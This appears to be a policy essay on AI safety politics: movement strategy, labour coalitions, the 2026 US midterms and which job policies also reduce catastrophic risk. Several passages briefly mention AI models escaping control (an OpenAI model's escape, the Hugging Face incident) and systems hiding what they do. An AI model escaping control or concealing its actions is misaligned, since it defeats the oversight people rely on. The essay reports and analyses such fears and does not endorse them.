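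The comparison with climate campaigning partly supports him. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which researches protest, says climate groups can disagree about tactics because they share the goal of slowing and reversing global heating. But they can also check their progress against the temperature record. AI campaigners can count incidents such as the escape of OpenAI's model, but a year without one might only mean that the systems had become better at hiding what they did.

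The problem of changing demands seems easier to solve. A movement can keep the same demand for years if it asks for a regulator with the authority to limit computing power, rather than for a fixed limit that will need to be revised. However, that demand is less stirring than the demand to leave the European Union.

Leicht's third argument is that a movement would have to recruit people through existing grievances, including job displacement, inequality and dislike of technology companies. These have more political appeal than loss of control over AI, and he expects them to take over once the leaders struggle to say what members should demand. Politicians could then satisfy a general wish for "AI regulation" with laws that do nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

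His last main argument concerns astroturfing, or making a funded campaign look like spontaneous public support. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht attributes the vote to real public opposition, voiced by Steve Bannon, the populist broadcaster and former adviser to Donald Trump, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator. If safety donors had already been building groups on the populist right, he thinks, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed that opposition as bought. Politicians listen to 5,000 protesters because they assume many other voters agree, and they have less reason to assume this if a donor recruited the protesters.

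Leicht also worried that the public would judge moderate organisations by a movement's worst members, and events of the kind he feared have since occurred. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the language. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and the man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack, but OpenAI's head of global affairs blamed the rhetoric of "doomers", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. However, the suspect had written about extinction, not jobs, so a narrower movement would have faced the same accusation. Transformer suggests that political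 organising might even prevent violence by giving angry people something else to do.

McCoy calls Leicht's position "emblematic of the sort of anti-politics" found in AI safety. He argues that Congress will act anyway, and that the law will leave out the concerns of a community that avoids politics. Extinction also already comes last in tests of which AI dangers move the public, so campaigners focused on it have less to lose from sharing a platform than campaigners for a popular cause would. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to rely on private meetings with officials, but Leicht wants campaigners to keep seeking public support and to organise it differently.

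### Narrow groups and shared demands

Leicht proposes a mix of small organisations, each representing one group of people on one issue. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has made progress by supporting legislation against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Other groups could represent workers, or artists concerned about copyright. A group with a single purpose would be harder for stronger causes to take over, and a scandal in one group would do less damage to the rest.

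He also sees an advantage in outsiders not identifying these groups mainly with AI safety, which is hard to reconcile with his warning about astroturfing. If donors who feared extinction funded a workers' group that never mentioned it, a journalist could expose the group as a front. That would do more harm than anything a journalist could reveal about a movement that was open about its fears. The plan is safer if the workers run their own group and would keep going without the donors, but such a group might never ask for anything that reduces catastrophic risk.

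Felix de Simone, organising director of PauseAI US, says the group welcomes people with any concern about AI as long as they agree with its proposed solutions. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, doubts that alliances between people with different concerns can last. He expects passionate people with a poor understanding of the subject to overwhelm them, and says the two sides can't agree on the facts about issues such as data centres' water use.

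Whether one group captures a coalition may depend less on the members' motives than on who can declare victory. Suppose 8,000 people join over jobs and 2,000 over extinction risk, and the coalition demands both a retraining fund and compulsory testing of dangerous models. The government offers only the fund, which satisfies three quarters of those who joined over jobs, or 6,000 of the 10,000 members.

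- If the satisfied members simply leave, 4,000 people still demand testing, twice as many as if the 2,000 had campaigned alone.
- If the coalition decides by majority vote, 6,000 of its 10,000 members accept the offer, and the campaign for testing ends.

The members want the same things in both cases. Allies who fear the second outcome could agree at the start that each group may keep campaigning after the others settle, or that none will endorse a bill that doesn't include testing. A large union might refuse to accept such terms for a small partner. Local groups may find it easier to agree to them. A coalition formed in Pittsburgh in 2026 to campaign for AI safety and a US-China treaty has brought in two unions with about 1,000 members each.

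### Three choices and their costs

Leicht's earlier essay, from February 2025, predicted that labour politics would crowd out other AI issues. Leicht thought safety advocates could side with the workers and industries that AI threatens, side with the people who want to transform the economy with AI, or stay out of the conflict.

An alliance with workers whose jobs AI threatens could bring popular support for slowing its development, which would give researchers more time to make it safe. But AI safety would also start to look like opposition to technology. In 2025 this would have made it harder to persuade officials such as David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser.

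People who fear an AI catastrophe could plausibly ally with AI's enthusiasts, because many of them also expect enormous benefits if AI goes well and disagree with the enthusiasts mainly about how easily it could go badly. Those who fear catastrophe might not need a large political victory of their own if the faction in power adopted their proposals. But if voters turned against AI, the next government might reject safety policies along with everything else its predecessors had supported.

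Groups that join neither alliance can offer technical proposals to both parties and avoid the enemies that either alliance would bring. But neither party may care enough about the proposals to risk losing political support over them, and a slowdown or a large international organisation would be far too costly to pass on expert agreement alone. Staying out also requires discipline from every safety group, because if a few openly take sides, the other party may stop believing that the rest are neutral.

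The alliance with enthusiasts looks worse now that Sacks has left the White House and started a super PAC, and voters have elected a Congress much more hostile to the industry. Still, the president the enthusiasts supported can veto bills until January 2029, so safety advocates cannot ignore them.

### The actors' union and SB 1047

Leicht's example of the first choice is California's Senate Bill 1047. Safety advocates sought help with the bill from SAG-AFTRA, the powerful actors' union. The union endorsed it, but the two groups wanted rather different things.

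Scott Wiener, then a state senator, introduced the bill in 2024. It applied only to very large and expensive AI models. Their developers would have had to follow a published safety plan, undergo annual outside audits, protect employees who reported dangers and be able to shut a model down in an emergency. This was close to what moderate safety advocates had been asking for for years.

SAG-AFTRA was on strike for much of the second half of 2023, partly to stop studios from using digital copies of performers without consent or fair pay. SB 1047 contained nothing about digital copies, wages or layoffs. It could have helped actors by establishing that the state may regulate AI companies and by reducing everyone's risk of a catastrophe, but it would not have saved any acting jobs.

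OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it at the end of September 2024. He objected that it singled out models for their size and cost, regardless of how risky their uses were. Less than two weeks earlier, he had signed two other bills that SAG-AFTRA wanted, which restrict the use of digital copies of living and dead performers.

Newsom signed the actors' bills but vetoed SB 1047, the bill the safety advocates wanted. The union had not captured the safety campaign, since it never tried to change SB 1047's aims and kept supporting the bill after getting what it wanted. But because the two causes had separate bills, Newsom could please the actors and still veto the one that worried the technology companies. A single bill containing both sets of rules would have made that harder, though it would also have united film studios and AI companies against it.

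The case also shows the limits of an endorsement. A union risks little by signing a letter, but much more by telling a governor that its members will withhold money and volunteers over a veto. Few unions would do that for a bill that does not protect their members' work, so campaigners who want that kind of support probably have to offer something for workers in the same bill.

### Which party would campaign on jobs

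Leicht's *AI & Jobs* predicted in 2025 that Democrats would be more likely than Republicans to campaign against AI over employment. Populist Democrats already attacked large corporations and could easily add AI companies to their targets. Republicans had publicly embraced technology executives and relied on some of them for money. They also held power, and a governing party gains little from campaigning against something happening under its own government.

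Young, urban office workers, who tend to vote Democratic, seemed likely to be the most exposed to AI. Leicht thought some Republican voters might even enjoy seeing them lose their jobs. Republicans could also tell a hopeful story in which the country lost office jobs but gained manual ones building data centres. Leicht warned safety advocates not to assume that concern about jobs would lead to strong AI regulation, since parties might prefer to appeal to worried workers in other ways.

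Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont who usually votes with Democrats, fits the prediction well. He leads the progressive campaign for moratoriums and worker protections, and he also talks about extinction. In February 2026 he met Yudkowsky and Soares at their institute in Berkeley, and The Philadelphia Inquirer mentions a viral video about superhuman AI that he made with Jeffrey Ladish, a safety researcher who used to work at Anthropic. Sanders shows that a politician can campaign on both job loss and extinction, apparently without losing supporters over extinction.

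Some well-known Republicans are exceptions. Josh Hawley, a senator from Missouri, has sponsored one bill with a Democrat that would make employers report layoffs caused by AI, and another with Richard Blumenthal that would have the government evaluate advanced systems for dangers including loss of control. Bannon opposed the moratorium on state laws and signed a declaration on AI alongside Sanders, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, labour unions and a conservative think tank. The declaration's priorities included "Keeping Humans In Charge", which can mean both protecting workers' jobs and keeping control over a superhuman machine. The phrase may have attracted so many signatures because each signer could read it differently. The Philadelphia Inquirer cautions that these allies do not necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears.

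### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, calls AI a newly prominent issue and says candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots.

Democrats used the issue more, as Leicht had expected. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites an analysis which found that Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that technology and AI ranked sixth among the subjects of Democratic advertising by spending, ahead of crime. Among Republicans, a super PAC backed by Trump attacked Democrats for their links to data centres, and Florida's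 attorney general advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI.

Leicht was less accurate about the subject. The Democrats' campaign committee suggested messages about AI and data centres in almost half of the key House races, focusing on $80 billion in tax breaks for developers. Job loss was one of several complaints, and seldom the main one. The hopeful Republican story about construction work also seems to have persuaded few people. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Those votes were about buildings near people's homes, so they are only indirect evidence of what voters think about AI and work.

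Estimates of how much AI affected the election result depend on the question asked, as do poll results on extinction. Fewer than 0.5% of voters in a New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centres as the most important issue in their vote, and 3% in a Reuters/Ipsos poll called AI the country's most important problem. In NBC's exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor. This figure can be much higher because respondents can call several issues major factors but can name only one as the most important.

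Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly attributes the Democratic victories to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. These views may be close, since Hashim and his colleagues had suggested before the vote that AI fed broader worries about corruption, job loss and electricity bills, all of which favoured Democrats.

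Three kinds of groups spent heavily on AI in the elections. Gage distinguishes those who mainly fear catastrophe from populists, who object more to the people controlling AI than to the technology.

| Groups | Main sources of money | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Venture capitalists, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman | One permissive federal law in place of state laws | Lost all three competitive general-election races it entered |
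| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Binding rules for the leading AI companies | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | To make money from the AI industry a political liability | All ten candidates they opposed in the general election lost |

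Gage counts 11 defeats among candidates the two populist groups opposed, but this counts the Republican senator Jon Husted twice because both groups opposed him. Of the ten candidates who lost, one was a Democrat. A month before the vote, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported that Guardrails Alliance was opposing members of both parties in competitive districts.

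The spending complicates McCoy's claim that safety advocates cannot match the industry's money. Safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million, while the industry's side spent $27.9 million. But Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm, so much of the money for restraining AI companies came from an AI company. Opponents were already saying that the regulations safety groups wanted would favour Anthropic. Leicht's warning about manufactured support applies strongly to such donations, although they evidently did not stop the Democrats Public First backed from winning.

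Gage warns that in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, nobody can easily separate the effect of the money from that of the wave. Public First's results suggest that the wave mattered more. Public First supported candidates in both parties for the same cause, and most of them won or lost with their party. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a House seat in San Francisco with Public First's support, but he ran in one of the most Democratic places in the country.

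The results also leave safety advocates more dependent on one party. De Simone had said that they must avoid "at all costs" the partisan division that developed over climate change. Liberals are already more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity, and most of the Republicans Public First hoped to have as allies will not be in Congress.

### Whether candidates talked about catastrophe

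Candidates had an unusually good opportunity to talk about extinction when Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September, eight weeks before the election. That week, in *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, Janssen (2026) wrote that many politicians wanted immediate action. In *Washington wakes to the politics of doom*, Tharp (2026) wrote that the episode showed how unprepared political leaders were.

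At least one campaign, in Montana, ran an advertisement in which Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, warned that AI might cause human extinction. Hashim and colleagues mention it as a surprising case among advertisements that were mostly about data centres. Sanders raised both jobs and extinction in 2026, but he was not up for election. Most candidates who campaigned on jobs probably said little about catastrophe, since accounts of the election campaign list its themes as jobs, bills, children and data centres. This inference rests on a few summaries, and a count of speeches and advertisements could prove it wrong.

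Even Public First, which exists because its supporters fear catastrophe, chose the name "Jobs and Democracy" for its super PAC supporting Democrats. A voter who saw only that name at the end of an advertisement would have had no reason to connect it with loss of control over AI.

Candidates who said nothing about extinction may still vote for laws meant to prevent it. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 that requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved. He notes that with 56 senators, Democrats would need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, though Trump would still have to sign the bill. WilmerHale expects lawmakers to question companies about how they test models before release and monitor them afterwards. If Hashim is right, campaigners will get much of what they want from politicians elected largely for other reasons.

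However, the new majority does not agree on what to do first, and one party insider told Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), "There is no plan." *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* describes progressives who want moratoriums and protection for workers, business-friendly members who prefer milder versions, and others who would start with widely accepted rules on disclosure or children. Another group has adopted the safety lobby's demands, such as independent audits of the most advanced models. This supports McCoy's view that organised groups get their concerns onto the agenda. It also means that safety groups and unions, which opposed the same companies in November, will now compete for the same legislators' time.

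## Which job policies also reduce catastrophic risk

The Congress that takes office in January 2027 could pass several good laws for workers without making an AI catastrophe any less likely. Most proposals about jobs would change how employers use AI, but the disasters that campaigners fear most could begin before any employer buys the model, while an AI company is training it or using it internally.

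### Deployment and training

In a 2026 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, Leicht predicted that 10% unemployment would bring a pause on deploying AI (putting it to work, usually by selling access to it) but not necessarily on developing it. Voters would be upset that AI was suddenly everywhere, so politicians would stop it from spreading. An accountant who wants to keep her job has no particular reason to mind what an AI company does internally with its best model.

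People who fear catastrophe care a great deal about the AI that companies keep internal. Leicht's examples of truly dangerous events are thieves stealing an unreleased model and a developer losing control of one, as in the Hugging Face incident. He worries that hasty rules on released products would push companies to keep more of their AI work internal.

A law that protects office workers from AI could also speed up work on stronger models. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power, of which customers use 60 and its researchers use 40. If a law bars AI from most office work and halves customers' use, the company could give the spare 30 units to its researchers, who would then have 70, or 75% more than before. This might not last, because the lost sales helped pay for the company's computers, but investors could cover the gap for some time.

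The reverse can also happen. A limit on training that halved the researchers' share would free 20 units of computing for customers, giving them a third more and making AI labour cheaper. Leicht thinks a slowdown of roughly this kind, moving computing from training to wider use, could be good. It would delay the most dangerous models and those that could replace the most people, but some workers might lose their jobs to current models sooner.

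### The main policies compared

| Policy | Effect on unemployment | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Replaces income, but not work | None directly |
| Retraining | Helps if enough other jobs remain | None directly |
| Tax on the use of AI | Slows replacement, but also penalises employers who buy AI for staff they keep | Small, unless it also covers AI companies' training and research |
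| Reporting of AI layoffs | Saves no jobs by itself, but shows where help is needed | None, unless AI companies also report how much of their research AI does |
| Limits on AI in certain jobs | Delays losses in the protected occupations | Small for most jobs, larger for soldiers, police and AI researchers |
| Data-centre moratorium | Slows displacement over several years, at the cost of construction work | Slows training as well, unless companies build elsewhere |
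| Testing before release | Almost none | Makes released models safer, but misses models that companies use only internally |
| Pause on training stronger models | Protects work that current models cannot do, but could cause a recession | Large, if every leading company stops |

A basic income would support people without work, but it would leave them dependent on a government that may no longer need them. Leicht notes that most Americans opposed the idea in 2020, and he expects support to fall further once opponents tell voters that they would pay more than they received. Altman has promoted giving everyone a share of computing power instead, but few people who fear for their wages want that.

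How a government funds payments to households matters for safety. Some plans would give the government a stake in AI companies. Leicht told ChinaTalk that public revenue would then depend on a few developers, giving the government a reason to favour them over everyone else. Households that received the returns would also have a reason to oppose anything that cut the developers' profits, including a pause on training. Funding the payments from general taxation would weaken both incentives.

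Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced the main retraining bill in September 2026. It would tax large technology companies to fund training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net. *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), from Kelly's office, quotes supporters including the presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers. Unions can campaign wholeheartedly for a bill like this, but it would not restrict what AI companies build.

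Retraining also requires other jobs to exist. Leicht doubts that plumbing, nursing, teaching and data-centre construction could absorb everyone who leaves office work. He tentatively prefers a subsidy for hiring junior staff, which fits the evidence that AI has mostly affected young workers so far. Each employer saves money by hiring no juniors and hoping that others will train them, but if all employers do this, there will be too few experienced workers a few years later. The subsidy might be what he calls "a bridge to nowhere" if AI later replaces experienced staff too.

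Some candidates have proposed taxing tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure use. Leicht objects that this penalises the wrong employers. Suppose two firms each have 100 employees. One keeps them all and buys $2 million worth of AI, while the other dismisses 50 and buys $1 million worth. A 10% tax would cost the firm that kept its staff $200,000 and the firm that dismissed half of them $100,000. Leicht would rather raise money through the ordinary tax on company profits.

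A tax on AI sales would also miss the computing that developers use for themselves. A tax on all computing would reach it, but Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, lists "punitive taxation of compute regardless of use" among the bad ideas politicians might turn to in a crisis. Someone worried about catastrophe would want the tax to apply regardless of use, because that is how it would slow training.

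The best-known reporting bill is the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Josh Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner introduced in November 2025. It would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI's effects on their jobs to the Department of Labor every quarter, and the department would publish the results, according to Senator Mark Warner's office (2025). The reports would cover positions left unfilled as well as layoffs, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Unveil Bill Requiring AI Layoff Reporting*. Including unfilled positions is useful because the change in employment so far has come mostly through weaker hiring. But employers would decide which job changes to attribute to AI, and Leicht says some already blame AI for layoffs it did not cause.

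AI companies could file a similar report about themselves. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that companies quickly tell their governments about potentially catastrophic risks from research sped up by AI. If they also had to report how much of that research AI was doing, labour and safety officials would both get an early warning, because AI that can do research will probably soon be able to do many other jobs.

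Leicht expects many professions to ask for laws that reserve their work for people. He thinks these laws would delay job losses for a while, until people found ways around them. A company could sell something close to legal advice under another name, and people could download free models that no regulator controls. For most occupations, such laws would reduce catastrophic risk only slightly. Soldiers and police are an exception, because they can refuse orders.

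Data-centre moratoria are the one popular measure that would slow both job displacement and AI training, since both need computing power. Leicht thinks they could attract a broad populist following. But existing data centres would keep running, and companies could reserve more of their capacity for training. Companies could also build in other countries, and Leicht mentions Australia, which might add several gigawatts quickly. A moratorium in one American state would therefore do little to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and a national one might mostly move the work abroad, where American inspectors couldn't check it.

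The most detailed company proposal for testing came in June 2026 in Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares advanced models to aircraft. Independent testers would check models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model only because of those dangers, so one that could do the work of every accountant in the country would pass if it was otherwise safe.

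A pause on training would reduce catastrophic risk more than any other policy in the table. Leicht thinks an indefinite pause would crash the stock market, and that no government would knowingly cause a crash. If he is right about the crash, a pause would eliminate some jobs in the short run, even though it would protect other jobs from stronger models later. That would make it hard to promote as a policy for workers, unless campaigners can design a slower version that investors could accept.

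### Slowing the automation of AI research

AI research is one job where limiting the use of AI would help both to slow job loss and to reduce catastrophic risk. Companies increasingly use AI to develop newer models, so models that could do most office work will arrive sooner, and so will models that nobody can control. Keeping the newest AI out of AI research, even temporarily, should delay both.

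Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a limit of this kind on 30 November as one of five principles for a federal law. The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a much more capable model to help improve later ones. Companies would also assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee. The government could block dangerous training and internal use.

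The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). These are the middle values of wide ranges, and they rest on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Anthropic's 14-day wait, which it has adopted as an experiment, would delay the first event by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company kept it up.

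A worker who earns $60,000 a year and keeps their job for three and a half to five months longer gains $17,500 to $25,000 in wages. Six extra months of unemployment benefit at half pay would bring them $15,000. A union would therefore have a decent reason to support the waiting period even if none of its members has considered the risk of extinction.

The waiting period would not help people who are losing work to today's models, and Lifland thinks it is far too short to make AI safe. He wants many years of slowdown, which would probably need an agreement with China. He also wants a pause on AI research as soon as possible, to allow time to reach that agreement, and limits on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Both support the waiting period, and a longer one would also give workers more time.

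### Politics without policy

In 2025 Leicht described job loss as an issue with political support but no workable policy. The issue was easy to understand, and people remembered what earlier automation and trade had done to places such as the Rust Belt. Yet he found no proposal that a mainstream politician would feel good about introducing as a bill the next day. A basic income was unpopular, and limits on AI adoption would put a country's businesses at a disadvantage. He liked the idea of developing AI that assists workers instead of replacing them, but companies were moving toward replacement.

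Leicht expected politicians to act anyway, by adapting policies they already favoured. Supporters of unions might copy the restrictions on automation at American ports, opponents of monopoly might try to break up the links between AI developers and large technology companies, and supporters of tariffs might propose more tariffs. Experts with nothing better to offer would lose their influence. Leicht admitted that he had no complete answer. Among other things, he suggested combining weak policies, for example by limiting adoption while paying for research into AI that assists workers.

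The bills introduced since then are more sensible than he feared, and mainstream politicians evidently did feel good about introducing them. Besides the Kelly and Hawley–Warner bills, CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (October 2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden has proposed doubling the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) describes another bipartisan push for statistics.

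But the measures are small compared with the mass unemployment that Amodei has warned about. Longer benefits also do little for graduates who have never been hired, because people normally qualify through previous work. The states have been just as cautious. The Free Systems essay draws on three years of state AI bills, collected with AI agents, and reports that most of those about labour limited how employers monitor workers or let software hire and fire them. Its author knew of no state or federal bill, as of May 2026, that took populist action against mass displacement.

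Worse policies may come later. The Free Systems essay predicts a real backlash if unemployment rises by two percentage points and the public blames AI, though it concedes that the figure is arbitrary. That would take unemployment from November's 4.0% to 6%, the rate economists in a survey cited by the essay expect in 2030 if AI advances rapidly. The essay then expects demands for bans on AI in whole industries, rules requiring workers' consent to automation, much heavier taxes and action against the largest AI companies. Bans and consent rules would mostly restrict deployment, so even an angry response to job loss could leave dangerous training unrestricted.

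The essay recommends avoiding panic through laws that take effect only when a measure crosses a set threshold. Wyden's bill works this way. Campaigners could propose a similar trigger for catastrophic risk, such as a longer waiting period once AI does a certain share of a company's research.

Few of these ideas have become law. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) counted dozens of AI bills in Congress in September, but *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) said at the end of November that American legislation had largely stalled. California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws, which Anthropic supported, requiring AI developers to disclose things such as safety procedures and serious incidents. So at least some laws aimed at catastrophic risk have passed without relying on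 an argument about jobs.

### What people in seven countries want

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) studied what kind of AI regulation the public would choose. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people, with at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Asked on a scale from 1 to 7 whether AI requires regulation, people gave an average answer of 5.28. Country averages ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China, and the United States averaged 5.40.

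It is easy to agree that AI needs regulation, so the researchers also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from AI's harms or to promote innovation. Either governments or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally. This made eight possible proposals. Each person compared nine pairs, with three about AI at work, three about policing and three about war. The random variation let the researchers measure each feature's effect by comparing how often people chose proposals with and without it.

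People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, or about 56% of the time against 44%. This makes the preference look weaker than it was, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim. In the other 57%, safety must have won about

(0.56 − 0.43 × 0.5) / 0.57 ≈ 0.61,

or 61% of the time. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large as the preference for safety. Many respondents failed a test of whether they were reading carefully, but the results were much the same among the 8,631 who passed.

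Safety was about as popular for AI at work as for AI in war. For workplace AI, however, people had no clear preference about whether governments or firms should write the rules. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones, which is discouraging for anyone who wants a treaty between the two countries.

Support for regulation did not differ significantly by occupation. Lundgren and Tallberg take this to mean that people in all kinds of work worry about job displacement. It could equally mean that other worries drive support for regulation. They also sorted people into only four groups, including those outside the labour force, so their comparison can't distinguish translators from electricians. People who saw AI as a risk to society supported regulation more strongly and favoured safety over innovation by a wider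 margin.

Campaigners should not treat the 61% as support for limits on training. Respondents could have taken "safety" to mean protection from a biased hiring program just as easily as protection from a machine takeover, and they were not asked whether the rules should cover products or unreleased models. A fourth feature in the packages, specifying which of these the rules covered, could have shown whether the public sees any difference between them.

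### The reasons given for slowing down

The most prominent calls to slow AI in 2026 were not based on job loss. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. Their reason was that AI could soon improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. The statement does not mention employment, although it concerns the automation of the signatories' own profession. By September, a later version had 1,386 signatures.

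Amodei signed it too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) mentioned economic disruption once, in a list of AI's risks, but said that self-improving AI and the Hugging Face incident had persuaded him to support a slowdown. He feared that a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. In his November essay, he argued for the five principles mainly on the basis of the dangers of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

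In a June essay, Anthropic's CEO discussed unemployment and safety testing in separate parts. For jobs, he suggested wage insurance, tax incentives to keep staff and, if the losses proved lasting, a basic income. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) likewise reported a testing plan and an economic plan. He cares about both dangers and has warned about them publicly, but he chose different policies to address each.

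The Trump administration also acted for a reason other than jobs. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, recalls that it was publicly committed to doing nothing about AI until the hacking skill of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed it. By Leicht's account, worried banks went to the Treasury, and an executive order followed. Leicht thinks the resulting policy is too specific to cyberattacks. Early access to a model helps defenders repair software, but nobody could make and stockpile vaccines against every new pathogen in the same way.

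Congress has mostly handled job loss and catastrophic AI risk separately, even in Hawley's own bills. A week after Coxon's resignation, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for "catastrophic" risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

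Stanton describes Democratic leaders as wanting a bill that responds to public anxieties about AI, which range from extinction to mass unemployment. Worry about jobs may still win some votes for compulsory testing, but legislators could satisfy those constituents with a retraining fund instead.

Companies might even offer to support help for workers in exchange for Congress stopping the states from regulating AI. Amodei says he would oppose broad limits on the states. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause. Other companies may prefer the trade.
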